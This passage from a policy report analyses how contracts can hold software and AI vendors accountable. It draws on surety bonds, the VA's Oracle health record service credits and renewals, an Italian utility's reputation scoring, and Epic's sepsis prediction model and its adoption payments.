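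Ordinary escrow run by a single company produced exactly the same reduction. The blockchain is therefore useful only if the customer and operator do not trust one company to hold the money and pay out fairly. The scheme also needs people willing to check claims. When nobody challenged inflated claims in the test, losses rose about fivefold. The scheme does not cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damage to reputation, which are among the losses customers may fear most.

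The bond in Resourced Authority can reduce the amount of money a company has at risk, because a company that keeps its agent within the authorised limits cannot lose more than the bond. If the bond is $1 million and the agent does $5 million of harm, a company that could have paid the full $5 million has less at stake than it would without the scheme, while a start-up that could have paid only $200,000 has more.

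Only people who contributed to stopping the agent can receive compensation, so someone harmed by the agent gets nothing if they took no part. Chandra and colleagues prove results about how people would contribute and when the agent could run, but they do not prove that the bond would make the agent's owner more careful. They limit the scheme to reversible harm that a trusted party can verify. They also leave open how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who decide whether it may run.

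### Failures that strike many customers at once

A surety can survive a few defaults because most of its other vendors will perform. For example, a surety that backs 100 vendors, each with a $250,000 bond and a 1 percent chance of default in a year, expects to pay $250,000 a year. A reserve of $1.25 million would cover five defaults, and if defaults are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is about 0.05 percent.

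Now suppose all 100 vendors build their products on the same AI model, and a faulty update makes them all default together. The average annual cost is still $250,000, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the surety owes $25 million. The surety would have to hold far more money in reserve and charge for it, or limit how many vendors using the same model it backs. Builders can also fail together, for example in a recession, but a mistake on one site does not normally appear on every other site the same day.

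Hua and colleagues' simulation draws each failure independently, so it does not test what happens when many failures occur together. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with a bond worth ten times the maximum payment for a single claim. The bond covered bursts of up to eight failures in full but fell short when 16 happened together. With a maximum payment of $1,000, the bond would hold $10,000. If an update caused 1,000 losses of $1,000 each before anyone noticed, the bond would cover 1 percent of the total. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest giving some claims priority, paying every claim in part, or bringing in an outside surety, which would face the same problem on a larger scale.

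### Which features of construction carry over

A building contract ends when the building is complete, so the surety knows roughly how long its promise will last. An AI system may stay in use for years and change many times. A surety could issue one-year bonds and require the vendor to get the surety's consent before a major update, much as sureties on federal projects must consent to changes in a building contract. If the surety refused to renew, the buyer would have an early warning. The buyer would also need a contractual right to leave, because it could otherwise end up depending on a system that nobody would guarantee.

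Default is usually easy to see on a building site, because the contractor stops work or misses its deadline. An AI vendor can deliver on time and answer every support call while its system makes thousands of wrong decisions. Even a bond for the full $47 million would probably not have helped the people Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused, because the state was the buyer, was satisfied with the software and would have had no reason to make a claim.

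The surety's knowledge is the hardest part of construction bonding to copy. Sureties have a century of experience with builders, and another builder can usually take over a half-finished school. They have much less evidence for judging a vendor whose model is a few months old, and a replacement vendor may be unable to use any of the first one's work. Insurers that back vendors' guarantees for AI products face a similar problem.

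For now, bonds seem best suited to the risk that an AI vendor runs out of money or abandons a project, since sureties already know how to judge a company's finances. For a bond to also cover bad decisions by the AI system, the contract would have to define them as a default. A county could, for example, treat an error rate above 2 percent in two independent checks in a row as a default, and send the surety the results of each check. The surety could then raise the premium or refuse to renew the bond before the county had to make a claim.

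## The US veterans' health record: service credits and yearly renewal

A performance bond pays only when a vendor defaults. When software keeps running but works badly, buyers usually rely on service credits and on their right to leave when the contract ends. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has tried both with the supplier of its electronic health record, which clinicians use to read patients' histories, write notes and order medicines. The system is not AI, but the vendor runs and often updates it, as AI vendors do with the models they host.

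### A contract with weak penalties

In May 2018 VA awarded Cerner, a health software company, a ten-year contract worth up to nearly $10 billion without competitive bidding. VA wanted the system that DOD was already adopting, so that one record could follow a patient from military service into VA care, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2025). VA first used the system in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020 and added four more sites in 2022. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022 and took over the contract.

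VA's inspector general (VA OIG) traced many of the later problems to the contract in a 2024 report called *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System Major Performance Incidents*. Cerner promised that the system would be available 99.9 percent of the time each month. If it fell short, VA's only remedy was a credit. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the system could be down for 43 minutes before Cerner owed anything. The target counted only outages, meaning unplanned periods when the entire system was unusable. A system that was slow all day, or in which doctors could not order medicines, still counted as available.

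The inspector general counted 826 major incidents between October 2020 and March 2024. The vendor was responsible for 654 of them and VA for the other 172.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Hours of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that included an outage | 27 | 93 |
| Slow performance, no outage | 79 | 192 |
| Missing or faulty functions only | 720 | 1,624 |
| Total | 826 | 1,909 |

Incidents that included an outage accounted for only about 5 percent of the disruption clinicians experienced, so the original target left out nearly all of it.

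The credits were small compared with what VA paid the vendor. The vendor missed the target in five months between November 2020 and March 2022 and gave VA a credit for each. Representative Matt Rosendale said VA had withheld $156,750 for missed uptime, according to FedScoop's *Rep. Rosendale questions size of penalty imposed on Cerner-Oracle by VA*. By March 2023, the vendor had refunded about $325,100 of the $4.4 billion it had received, Senator Jon Tester said at a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the Future Path of VA's Electronic Health Record Modernization Program* (2023). That is about $74 for every $1 million.

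The day before that hearing, VA had told Congress about at least six more cases of harm to veterans, four of them fatal, that had some connection to care delivered through the system.

VA also did not send its first formal letter of concern about the system's performance until April 2022, nearly 18 months after the launch in Spokane.

### The new terms of May 2023

The first five years of the contract ended in May 2023, and VA could extend it for another five. VA had more bargaining power than usual because only five sites used the system, it had just halted nearly all further deployments, and some members of Congress wanted to end the project.

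VA replaced the five-year extension with five one-year terms. In a summary quoted in Roll Call's *VA renegotiates health record modernization contract*, VA said this would give it "the opportunity to review our progress and renegotiate again in a year". The new contract also had 28 performance metrics. VA declined to detail them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *VA, Oracle Cerner agree on modified contract for troubled computer system*, but later audits and hearings revealed the main ones.

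| | Original terms | Terms from May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of extension | Five years | One year at a time, up to five |
| Time without an outage | 99.9 percent a month | 99.95 percent a month |
| Time without other major incidents | No target | 93 percent a month, then 95 percent from September 2023 |
| Help-desk tickets | Deadlines without credits | Credits for missed deadlines from September 2023 |

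VA said the new terms would have produced 30 times as much in credits for past outages, according to Healthcare IT News' *VA renews Oracle Cerner EHR modernization contract, with renegotiated terms*. If that multiple applied to the whole $325,100 in credits, Oracle would have refunded about $9.8 million, still only 0.2 percent of what it had received.

The target for incidents other than outages was an important addition because it covered most of the disruption. But it was lenient, since a system that is free of incidents 95 percent of the time can still have 36 hours of them in a 30-day month.

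Another metric limited freezes of more than five seconds to an average of 50 a day or fewer for 99% of users. By September 2023 the figure was about 20, well within Oracle's target. Kurt DelBene, then VA's chief information officer, told Congress that 20 freezes a day was unacceptable, according to the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2024). He said the yearly terms would let VA tighten such targets over time.

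### Whether the credits changed anything

The best evidence that credits influenced Oracle comes from the help desk. GAO found that after credits took effect in September 2023, Oracle met its targets for the share of tickets resolved on time. It kept exceeding separate limits on how long any one ticket could stay open, and those limits carried no credits.

One would expect this from a vendor that responds to money. Oracle had to resolve 90 percent of high-priority tickets within 16 hours. Once a ticket missed that deadline, Oracle had no further financial reason to hurry, just as a vendor has none after missing the due date for a delivery bonus. The contract also set a 64-hour limit to prevent long delays, but Oracle owed no credit for exceeding it. VA officials told GAO they had left out credits for that limit because they were concentrating on more critical metrics, such as outages.

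There are other explanations. The oldest tickets may have been the hardest to resolve. VA OIG also describes the outer limits as limits on how long VA takes to confirm a fix, so VA may have caused some of the misses. Ticket performance had begun to improve by July 2023, two months before the credits applied, although Oracle already knew the credits were coming.

The case is weaker for outages, because most of the improvement came before the new contract. Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive, told the Senate in March 2023 that average monthly downtime had fallen from 345 minutes before Oracle bought Cerner to 21 minutes in January and February. Downtime of 21 minutes would have been just low enough to avoid a credit even under the stricter target of 99.95 percent. Oracle had added engineers after the purchase, and VA had started its own performance improvement programme in February 2022.

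The improvement lasted, though. In testimony for Oracle, Verma (2025) reported that the company met the outage target in 25 of the 29 months from July 2023 to November 2025. Major incidents of all kinds also fell, from about 26 a month in the year before the new contract to about 18 a month in the ten months after it, based on the inspector general's figures. VA added no sites between the summer of 2022 and March 2024, which probably helped, since each new site brings new users and new faults.

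In September 2024, 69 percent of the clinicians who answered VA's survey were still dissatisfied with the system, according to GAO. The share who disagreed that it enabled them to deliver high-quality care had fallen from 78 percent in 2022 but was still 47 percent. VA's descriptions of the 28 metrics cover reliability, response times and links to other systems, so a vendor could score well on all of these even if its software made doctors' work harder.

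### Updates that broke the system

The inspector general examined 35 incidents closely. Poor control of changes to the system caused 18 of them, and those 18 accounted for 66 of the 104 hours of disruption in the sample. One update contained a stray special character that corrupted the login details of 872 users in Spokane, who lost access to part of the system for ten hours. Another five incidents lasted longer or did more damage because Oracle was not monitoring the right things. In one, a security certificate expired because nobody had entered it in the tool that tracks expiry dates.

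The worst incident, in March 2022, also followed a change. Patients' charts in Spokane began to show other patients' notes and laboratory results. The medical centre's director told staff to stop using the system and treat all its data as corrupted. The disruption lasted 27 hours.

The auditors deliberately drew more of these 35 incidents from some categories than others, so most of them are not a random sample of everything that went wrong. But Oracle reached a similar conclusion from its own records, telling Congress that changes to the system caused about half of the incidents it was responsible for in 2023. That August, a major update lowered incident-free time to 91.93 percent, below the target of 93 percent, and Oracle issued a credit. Without the update, the figure would have been 95.44 percent.

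Oracle said it then overhauled how it released updates. Even before that, the August update had caused 2,372 minutes of disruption, a third less than the February update, although it was nearly twice as large.

A credit for incidents gives the vendor a reason to test its updates more carefully, but also a reason to release fewer of them. Fewer updates could hurt VA, which still had about 1,800 complex change requests waiting in February 2025. VA also created some of the risk by customising the software heavily and asking for functions that Oracle had never supplied to anyone else, such as a link to VA's mail-order pharmacy. A contract could account for this by charging the vendor the full credit when it skips an agreed test and a smaller one when an update passes the test but still causes an incident.

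### Who holds the outage data

To calculate a credit, VA has to know how long a problem with the system lasted and who was at fault. It depended on Oracle for much of this information. VA OIG found that VA did no continuous monitoring of its own. VA staff could see selected figures on Oracle's dashboard but not all the data behind them. VA used Oracle's reports to calculate what Oracle owed and had no formal procedure for checking the metrics or the credits.

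Fault was just as hard to establish. After an incident, engineers from both sides joined a conference call and agreed which side was responsible for it once they had an initial idea of the cause. Neither the contract nor the two sides' guidance named anyone to settle disagreements.

Suppose incidents affect the system for 50 hours in a 30-day month. If Oracle caused all of them, incident-free time is 93.1 percent, and Oracle owes a credit. If the engineers attribute 15 of those hours to VA's network, Oracle's incident-free time rises to 95.1 percent, and it owes no credit.

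VA and Oracle had different records of how long Oracle took to raise the priority of the first report of mixed-up charts in Spokane. VA's ticketing system indicated 21 hours and 29 minutes, while Oracle's indicated about 40 minutes. Any credit for a slow response would depend on which record the parties used.

VA could not be sure the credits were right. Of the 28 sampled incidents that Oracle caused, 20 had incomplete reports. Some of these gave only a theory about the cause or did not explain how Oracle would prevent a repeat. The audit did not find that Oracle had underpaid, and Oracle reported its own failure in August 2023.

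Some failures never entered the data. In a 2023 survey, only 26 percent of VA employees agreed that the system had been available when they needed it over the previous two weeks, while the official figure for the core system was above 99 percent. The official figure covers all 24 hours of the day, including nights when few people are working, and leaves out faults that affect one person or one clinic. A slow repair can produce a credit only if someone reports the fault, and Rosendale said many employees had given up filing tickets, much as military mechanics left warranty repairs unclaimed.

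VA agreed with all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. At the end of March 2026, VA OIG's page for the audit listed five as complete, including new procedures for clinicians to follow when the system is down. The four still open were the ones that would give VA more control over the evidence:

- getting real-time data from Oracle
- verifying the metrics and credits
- measuring response times consistently, whoever caused the incident
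- requiring complete reports on causes and repairs

VA had promised to finish the procedure for verifying credits by December 2024. It may have fewer people to do the work. By May 2025, the office that manages the project had lost some staff to layoffs and resignations, and VA had cancelled several support contracts, according to Washington Technology's *VA must ‘put onus back on Oracle’ to right EHR deployment* (2025).

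The public cannot check the credits either. VA does not appear to have published the total credits it has received since May 2023, and Oracle did not give the amount of its August 2023 credit.

An AI buyer would depend even more on its vendor's data, because the vendor's logs may hold the only record of which model version produced a wrong answer. A buyer can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copy of every input and output, requiring the vendor to label each output with the model's version, and running its own tests every day. The contract should also state whose record counts when the two differ, and name an outsider to decide who caused a failure.

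### Whether VA could leave

The threat of non-renewal could be a far stronger incentive than the credits. Suppose Oracle expects another $17 billion from VA and a 10 percent profit on it, or $1.7 billion. If poor performance raised the chance of losing the contract by one percentage point, Oracle's expected loss would be $17 million, more than the $9.8 million it might have refunded for two and a half years of failures under the new terms.

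But Oracle has to believe that VA might leave. VA would gain from switching only if a better system were worth more than the cost of replacing Oracle's at the sites that already use it, and that cost grows with every deployment. Suppose replacement costs $50 million per site and a better system would be worth $2 billion to VA over its lifetime. With six sites converted, switching would cost $300 million, and the threat to leave would be credible. At 40 sites, switching would cost as much as the better system is worth. With all 170 sites converted, it would cost $8.5 billion, and Oracle could safely ignore the threat.

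In some ways VA's position is worse than this example suggests. It had abandoned three earlier attempts to modernise its records since 2001, and leaving Oracle would mean giving up the record it shares with DOD. In 2023 Tester ruled out abandoning modernisation, even as he threatened to look for other partners. VA can fall back on VistA, the system it built decades ago, which most of its hospitals still use. VistA is expensive to maintain, but in the 2023 survey 56 percent of its users said it enabled them to deliver high-quality care, compared with 10 percent for Oracle's system. VA will lose this fallback as it moves its hospitals to Oracle.

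VA's more credible threat was to stop deploying the system at new sites. During the pause, it kept paying Oracle to run and improve the system at existing sites, but Oracle could not earn the money for new deployments. In that time, VA and Oracle made more than 1,500 configuration changes and delivered six of the seven improvements that pharmacists and other clinicians had requested. The pause also gave both sides time to do this work, so the results don't show that it motivated Oracle. Still, a buyer that installs software in stages can hold back the next stage without replacing the software it already uses.

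No yearly renewal so far has led to a public break between VA and Oracle Health. When the first one-year term ended in May 2024, VA extended it by a month to continue negotiating, then awarded another 11 months. DelBene had expected to tighten some targets at this renewal. In its announcement (reposted by Anthracite, 2024, as *VA awards second option period to Oracle Health*), VA instead named system improvements and greater predictability in hosting, deployment and support as the main aims of the negotiations.

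VA resumed deployments in Michigan in April 2026 and scheduled 13 sites for the year. In August it raised the contract's ceiling from just under $10 billion to about $27 billion and added three one-year options that could extend the work to May 2031, according to Washington Technology's *VA boosts EHR modernization contract with Oracle by $17B*. VA blamed "unanticipated complexities" for slowing deployment and using up the money early. It had expected to reach the old ceiling by the end of 2026, which left a few months to raise the ceiling or stop work.

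The higher ceiling does not commit VA to spending the full amount, and VA can still decline each yearly option. But VA said it needed the increase to continue until all its medical centres had moved to the system, so Oracle has little reason to fear losing the contract next year. The yearly renewals are now more useful for changing the metrics and credits than for threatening to leave, and VA will have less power to demand changes as more hospitals depend on Oracle. In 2023, when only five sites used the system, VA could have agreed with Oracle that the targets would tighten automatically each year.

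### Suppliers that compete on their records

A buyer with several suppliers can reward good work without threatening to drop anyone completely. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016) studied a large utility in central Italy that tried this with contractors who worked on street lighting and electrical substations.

In 2007 the utility began to audit its contractors' work on 136 points. Some covered worksite safety, since accidents can be fatal, and the rest covered the quality of the work. Three months later, the utility told contractors that it would turn the results into a reputation score and use it to award future contracts. Price would count for 75 percent of a bid's total score and reputation for 25 percent.

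To see how much such a score could be worth, suppose a bid earns one price point for each percent it takes off the utility's maximum price, and the reputation score is the percentage of audit points the contractor meets. The total is

0.75 × discount + 0.25 × reputation.

A contractor with a reputation of 80 gains 13.75 points over one with a reputation of 25. The weaker contractor would have to offer a discount about 18 percentage points larger to catch up.

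Before the announcement, contractors complied with 25 percent of the audited points. After five meetings at which the utility explained the scheme and shared overall results, compliance was above 80 percent. Nearly all active contractors improved on both safety and quality. The utility was still awarding every contract to the lowest bidder, because legal constraints delayed the new auctions until 2010, so the prospect of future rewards was apparently enough to raise compliance.

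Contractors improved most on the points that carried the most weight in the score, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would predict. They do not seem to have neglected the rest of their work, since delays and cost overruns, which the utility did not score, did not get worse. The utility's engineers considered the 136 points a complete list of what mattered for safety and quality, which left contractors little to neglect, but few buyers of AI could write such a complete list.

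The effect on prices depended on competition among contractors. Only a contractor that won work could earn a score, so winning a contract was worth more than the profit on it, and bids fell while contractors were building their reputations. Once they all had good scores, they lost this reason to bid low but still had to pay for better work, so prices rose. Decarolis and colleagues estimate the eventual increase at between zero and 9 percent of the utility's maximum price. They compared the utility's prices with those of other Italian public buyers, which makes a general change in the market a less likely explanation.

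The higher prices cost the utility at most €2.4 million a year. Decarolis and colleagues value the lives saved by better safety at €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, without counting injuries or better quality. This estimate is less certain than the rise in compliance because it comes from the utility's own statistical model of how compliance affects fatal accidents, not from a count of deaths before and after.

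The rise in compliance can't be firmly attributed to the promised reward, because no similar group of contractors went through the same audits without it. Some contractors may have improved only because they learned in the meetings what the auditors were checking. Still, compliance rose more on heavily weighted points, which suggests that contractors were thinking about future contracts. Those who left the market resembled those who stayed, so most of the improvement probably came from companies changing their behaviour, not from bad ones leaving.

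Unlike VA, the utility collected its own evidence and had other contractors ready to take the next job. A large health record is hard to divide among rivals, but a county that uses AI to screen benefit claims could hire two vendors, check a random sample of each one's decisions, and send more of the next year's claims to the better one. The county would have to pay to connect both vendors to its systems, and it would gain less protection if both used the same underlying model.

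The law may limit how much weight a public buyer can give a vendor's record. US federal agencies have been able to weigh past performance heavily since a 1994 reform. In the European Union, rules adopted in 2014 let public buyers use a company's record to decide whether it may bid, but not to choose among the bidders, according to Decarolis and colleagues. Under those rules, a buyer could exclude a vendor with a very poor safety record but could not favor a vendor with an excellent record over one with an acceptable record.

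## Epic's sepsis prediction model: payments for adoption

Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, has paid hospitals for adopting features of its software, including a model that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment makes survival more likely, so a reliable warning would be valuable.

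Epic released the first version of the model in 2018. It turned data from a patient's record, including antibiotic orders, into a score from 0 to 100, which it updated several times an hour. Staff received an alert when the score reached a threshold. Each hospital chose its own threshold, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

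Epic included the model in its record software, which serves 54 percent of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Epic says it does not charge for the model, so a hospital had no separate payment to withhold if the predictions were poor.

### How the payments worked

In July 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic paid them through the Honor Roll, a programme it launched in 2017, under which hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, received $440,000 in 2018 as a credit against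 future Epic bills, according to the university's *Michigan Medicine awarded $440,000 for health IT contributions* (2018).

Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and encouraged features that save lives. Hospitals that joined had to use a model for predicting sepsis, but they could choose another vendor's or build their own. This is a fair answer to the charge that Epic paid only for its own product, but Epic's model was the easiest way to qualify because it was free and already in the hospital's software.

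Epic still runs the Honor Roll. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) lists eight categories, including ease of use, data exchange and "staying current", of which health systems must meet at least five. One that met all eight received $755,000, and another in the lowest tier received $418,000. Epic's other scheme, Gold Stars, offers no grants and measures how many features a health system has set up and how thoroughly staff use them. Neither scheme appears to measure whether the predictions are right.

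A payment for adoption can keep a bad model in use. Suppose false alerts cost a hospital $150,000 a year in nurses' time, and the model's correct alerts are worth $50,000. The hospital would save $100,000 a year by switching the model off. But if it would then lose a grant of $440,000 a year, and any other sepsis model would be expensive to install, it gains $340,000 a year by leaving the model on.

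Epic pays the same amount whether or not the model finds sepsis, so the payment gives it no reason to improve the model either. A hospital that relies on the payment might also hesitate to criticise the model. Michigan Medicine apparently did not hesitate, since its researchers published the most damaging study three years after the payment.

### What the Michigan researchers found

The study appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. It covered 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all stays, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. (NHLBI is the US government institute that supported the research.)

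The model caught 843 cases of sepsis, but it raised alerts on 6,971 stays, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Doctors promptly gave antibiotics to most of the 843 patients anyway. The other 183, who did not get antibiotics in time, were the patients the model could have helped most.

The study also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own figures. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. Pick one stay with sepsis and one without, at random, and let S₁ and S₀ be the model's scores for them. Then

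AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀).

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged, at every threshold. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks patients with sepsis above those without it has an AUC of 1.

Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", and NHLBI's summary called it 63 percent effective. Both misread the model's AUC of 0.63, which is not the share of stays it classified correctly. At Michigan's threshold of 6, that share was about 80 percent, mostly because the model raised no alert for patients who had no sepsis. A model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93 percent of stays, so a contract that promised "90 percent accuracy" could reward a model that finds no cases of sepsis.

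Epic and the Michigan researchers got different results partly because they defined sepsis differently. Michigan's lead researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone defined sepsis too imprecisely, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The team also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened, according to Medical Xpress (2021).

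### Epic's objections

Epic argued that Michigan had set its alert threshold too low, according to Healthcare Innovation, but Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also objected that the researchers had not first tuned the model to their hospital. This is a stronger point, because results did vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. But if the model needed tuning before it worked, hospitals could not rely on it as delivered.

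Epic pointed to better results elsewhere, saying that sepsis deaths fell by 22 percent at Prisma Health and by 7 percent at Yale after the hospitals started using the model. The published Prisma study covered 11,512 stays and used an alert threshold of 5, even lower than Michigan's. The model caught 86 percent of cases and had an AUC of 0.83.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Prisma study as highly prone to bias. The study compared patients before and after the alerts began, and it used billing codes to identify sepsis. Alerts can make staff notice milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. If 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 10 percent. If staff then diagnose another 280 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the rate falls by 22 percent, to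 7.8 percent, even though the number of deaths is the same.

### Alerts at the start of the pandemic

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured how the model's alerts changed when COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients on an average day, and the model raised 953 alerts. Three weeks after, the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, but the model raised 1,363 alerts a day, 43 percent more than before. At the old rate, it would have raised about 620. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent.

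The study did not measure accuracy, so this shows drift only in the number of alerts. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of the alerts may have been justified. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, the ranking still worked, but a threshold chosen for normal conditions produced more alerts than staff could handle.

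Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses at Michigan Medicine noticed the problem and said the number of alerts felt untenable. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, about a month after its first COVID-19 patient. The alerts had taken up nurses' time and attention, and pausing them left patients without an automatic warning. The hospital would have received nothing from a service credit for downtime, because the software was running normally.

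### What the vendor owed

A later public contract, Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Statewide Contract No. 23023* (2024), gives an idea of Epic's general terms, although each customer can negotiate its own. The contract makes the customer responsible for all final testing. Epic promises that its software will have no substantive errors during a warranty period but disclaims any warranty of accuracy. A model that runs as designed but misses most sepsis cases might not breach that promise.

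If Epic does not fix an error covered by the warranty, the customer's only remedy is to reject the affected product and get the licence fee back. If the product was free, there would be no fee to refund. A customer that does not reject the product in time has accepted it irrevocably. The contract also caps total liability for most claims at the previous 18 months' fees.

Epic can earn up to four more years on the Washington contract by meeting performance targets. The targets include security reports, technical support, proof of insurance and prompt payment of a fee to the state, but not clinical results. The contract lets Epic use customers' data to look for software problems. Epic could therefore probably monitor its models across many hospitals more cheaply than each hospital could on its own, but the warranty gives it little financial reason to do so.

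### The new version

Epic released a second version of the model to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals can now train the model on their own patients' records.

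*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test. It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which trained the model locally before using it. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold that catches 60 percent | Correct alerts |
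|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9 percent | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1 percent | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7 percent | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent |
| MetroHealth | 2.2 percent | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent |

The old model did worse at every site. Its AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of its alerts were correct. The new model is clearly better at ranking patients, but 74 to 87 percent of its alerts are still false. Because every site trained the new model locally, the study does not show how much of the benefit came from local training and how much from the new design. It also did not test whether fewer patients died.

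The 60 percent figure leaves out patients without a blood count who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42 percent of cases there.

### What prompted the repair

Epic told Becker's that it began work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. If that is right, the study did not prompt the project, but it may have influenced the result, since the new version addressed several of the researchers' criticisms, including the use of billing codes. Epic said it changed the definition of sepsis because Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. But experts had published Sepsis-3 in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

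Customers had known about problems for longer. Michigan had paused its alerts ten months before Epic says the work began, and employees at several major health systems told STAT that the model missed cases and raised false alarms. Some hospitals spent at least a year refining the model themselves and said that patients benefited afterward.

Payment is the least likely explanation for the repair. Epic did not charge for the model, the warranty put little or nothing at risk, and the Honor Roll rewarded hospitals for having a sepsis model of any quality. Epic's reputation probably mattered more to it than any of these terms, because hospitals that distrust its models might hesitate to buy its other software. Customers' complaints and Epic's own plans may well have started the repair, and publication may have added pressure to finish it, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

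Taxpayers paid for some of the testing that neither Epic nor most hospitals had done. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported the 2021 study, and the National Science Foundation helped fund Kamran and colleagues' work.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the repaired version. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one, according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. Epic offers free help with installation, but training the model on local data still takes work. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, had to match its own data to the model's inputs and train the model on about 250,000 visits. If a hospital can earn its grant with either version, the grant gives it no reason to switch.

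### What a local performance term would have to measure

A hospital that wanted to pay for the model only if it worked on the hospital's own patients would first have to define sepsis in the contract. Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, using three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Cases | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4 percent |
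| Medicare's quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8 percent |
| CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9 percent |

The alert threshold used for the last column varied by definition, but Sepsis-3 gave the largest share of correct alerts at every threshold. A vendor that could choose the definition after seeing these results would choose Medicare's if the contract paid for a high AUC, and Sepsis-3 if it paid for correct alerts. The hospital could choose the CDC's and pay less under either contract.

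The contract would also have to specify which scores count. Kamran and colleagues tested the old model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. Its AUC was 0.87 when they used scores from the whole stay, including those from after sepsis had developed. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had ordered tests or treatment for possible sepsis. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from the doctors' suspicions. A useful contract term would count only scores from before doctors ordered those tests or treatments.

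Treatment can make a correct alert look false by preventing the sepsis it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If staff ignore the alerts, 30 will look correct, but if staff respond and prevent 10 cases, only 20 will. A vendor paid for the share of alerts that look correct would earn more at a hospital that ignored them.

Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, an infection counts as suspected when doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so an alert that leads a doctor to do both can help a doubtful case qualify as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, but these hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

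The cleanest solution is to run the model silently, as Mass General Brigham did for more than five months in 2024. The model scored every patient, but clinicians did not see the scores, so they could not affect treatment. A hospital could test each new version this way while the current one keeps sending alerts. Those alerts would still affect treatment, but switching off a working model to get a clean test would be hard to justify.

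A fixed target could also reward or punish the vendor for a change in patients. A contract could avoid this by comparing the model with a simple alternative on the same patients. Kamran and colleagues built such an alternative from vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits. Before patients met the definition of sepsis, the simple model's AUC was 0.60 and Epic's was 0.62. Before treatment began, the simple model's was 0.51 and Epic's was 0.47. Epic would have earned nothing under a contract that paid only for a clear improvement over the simple model.

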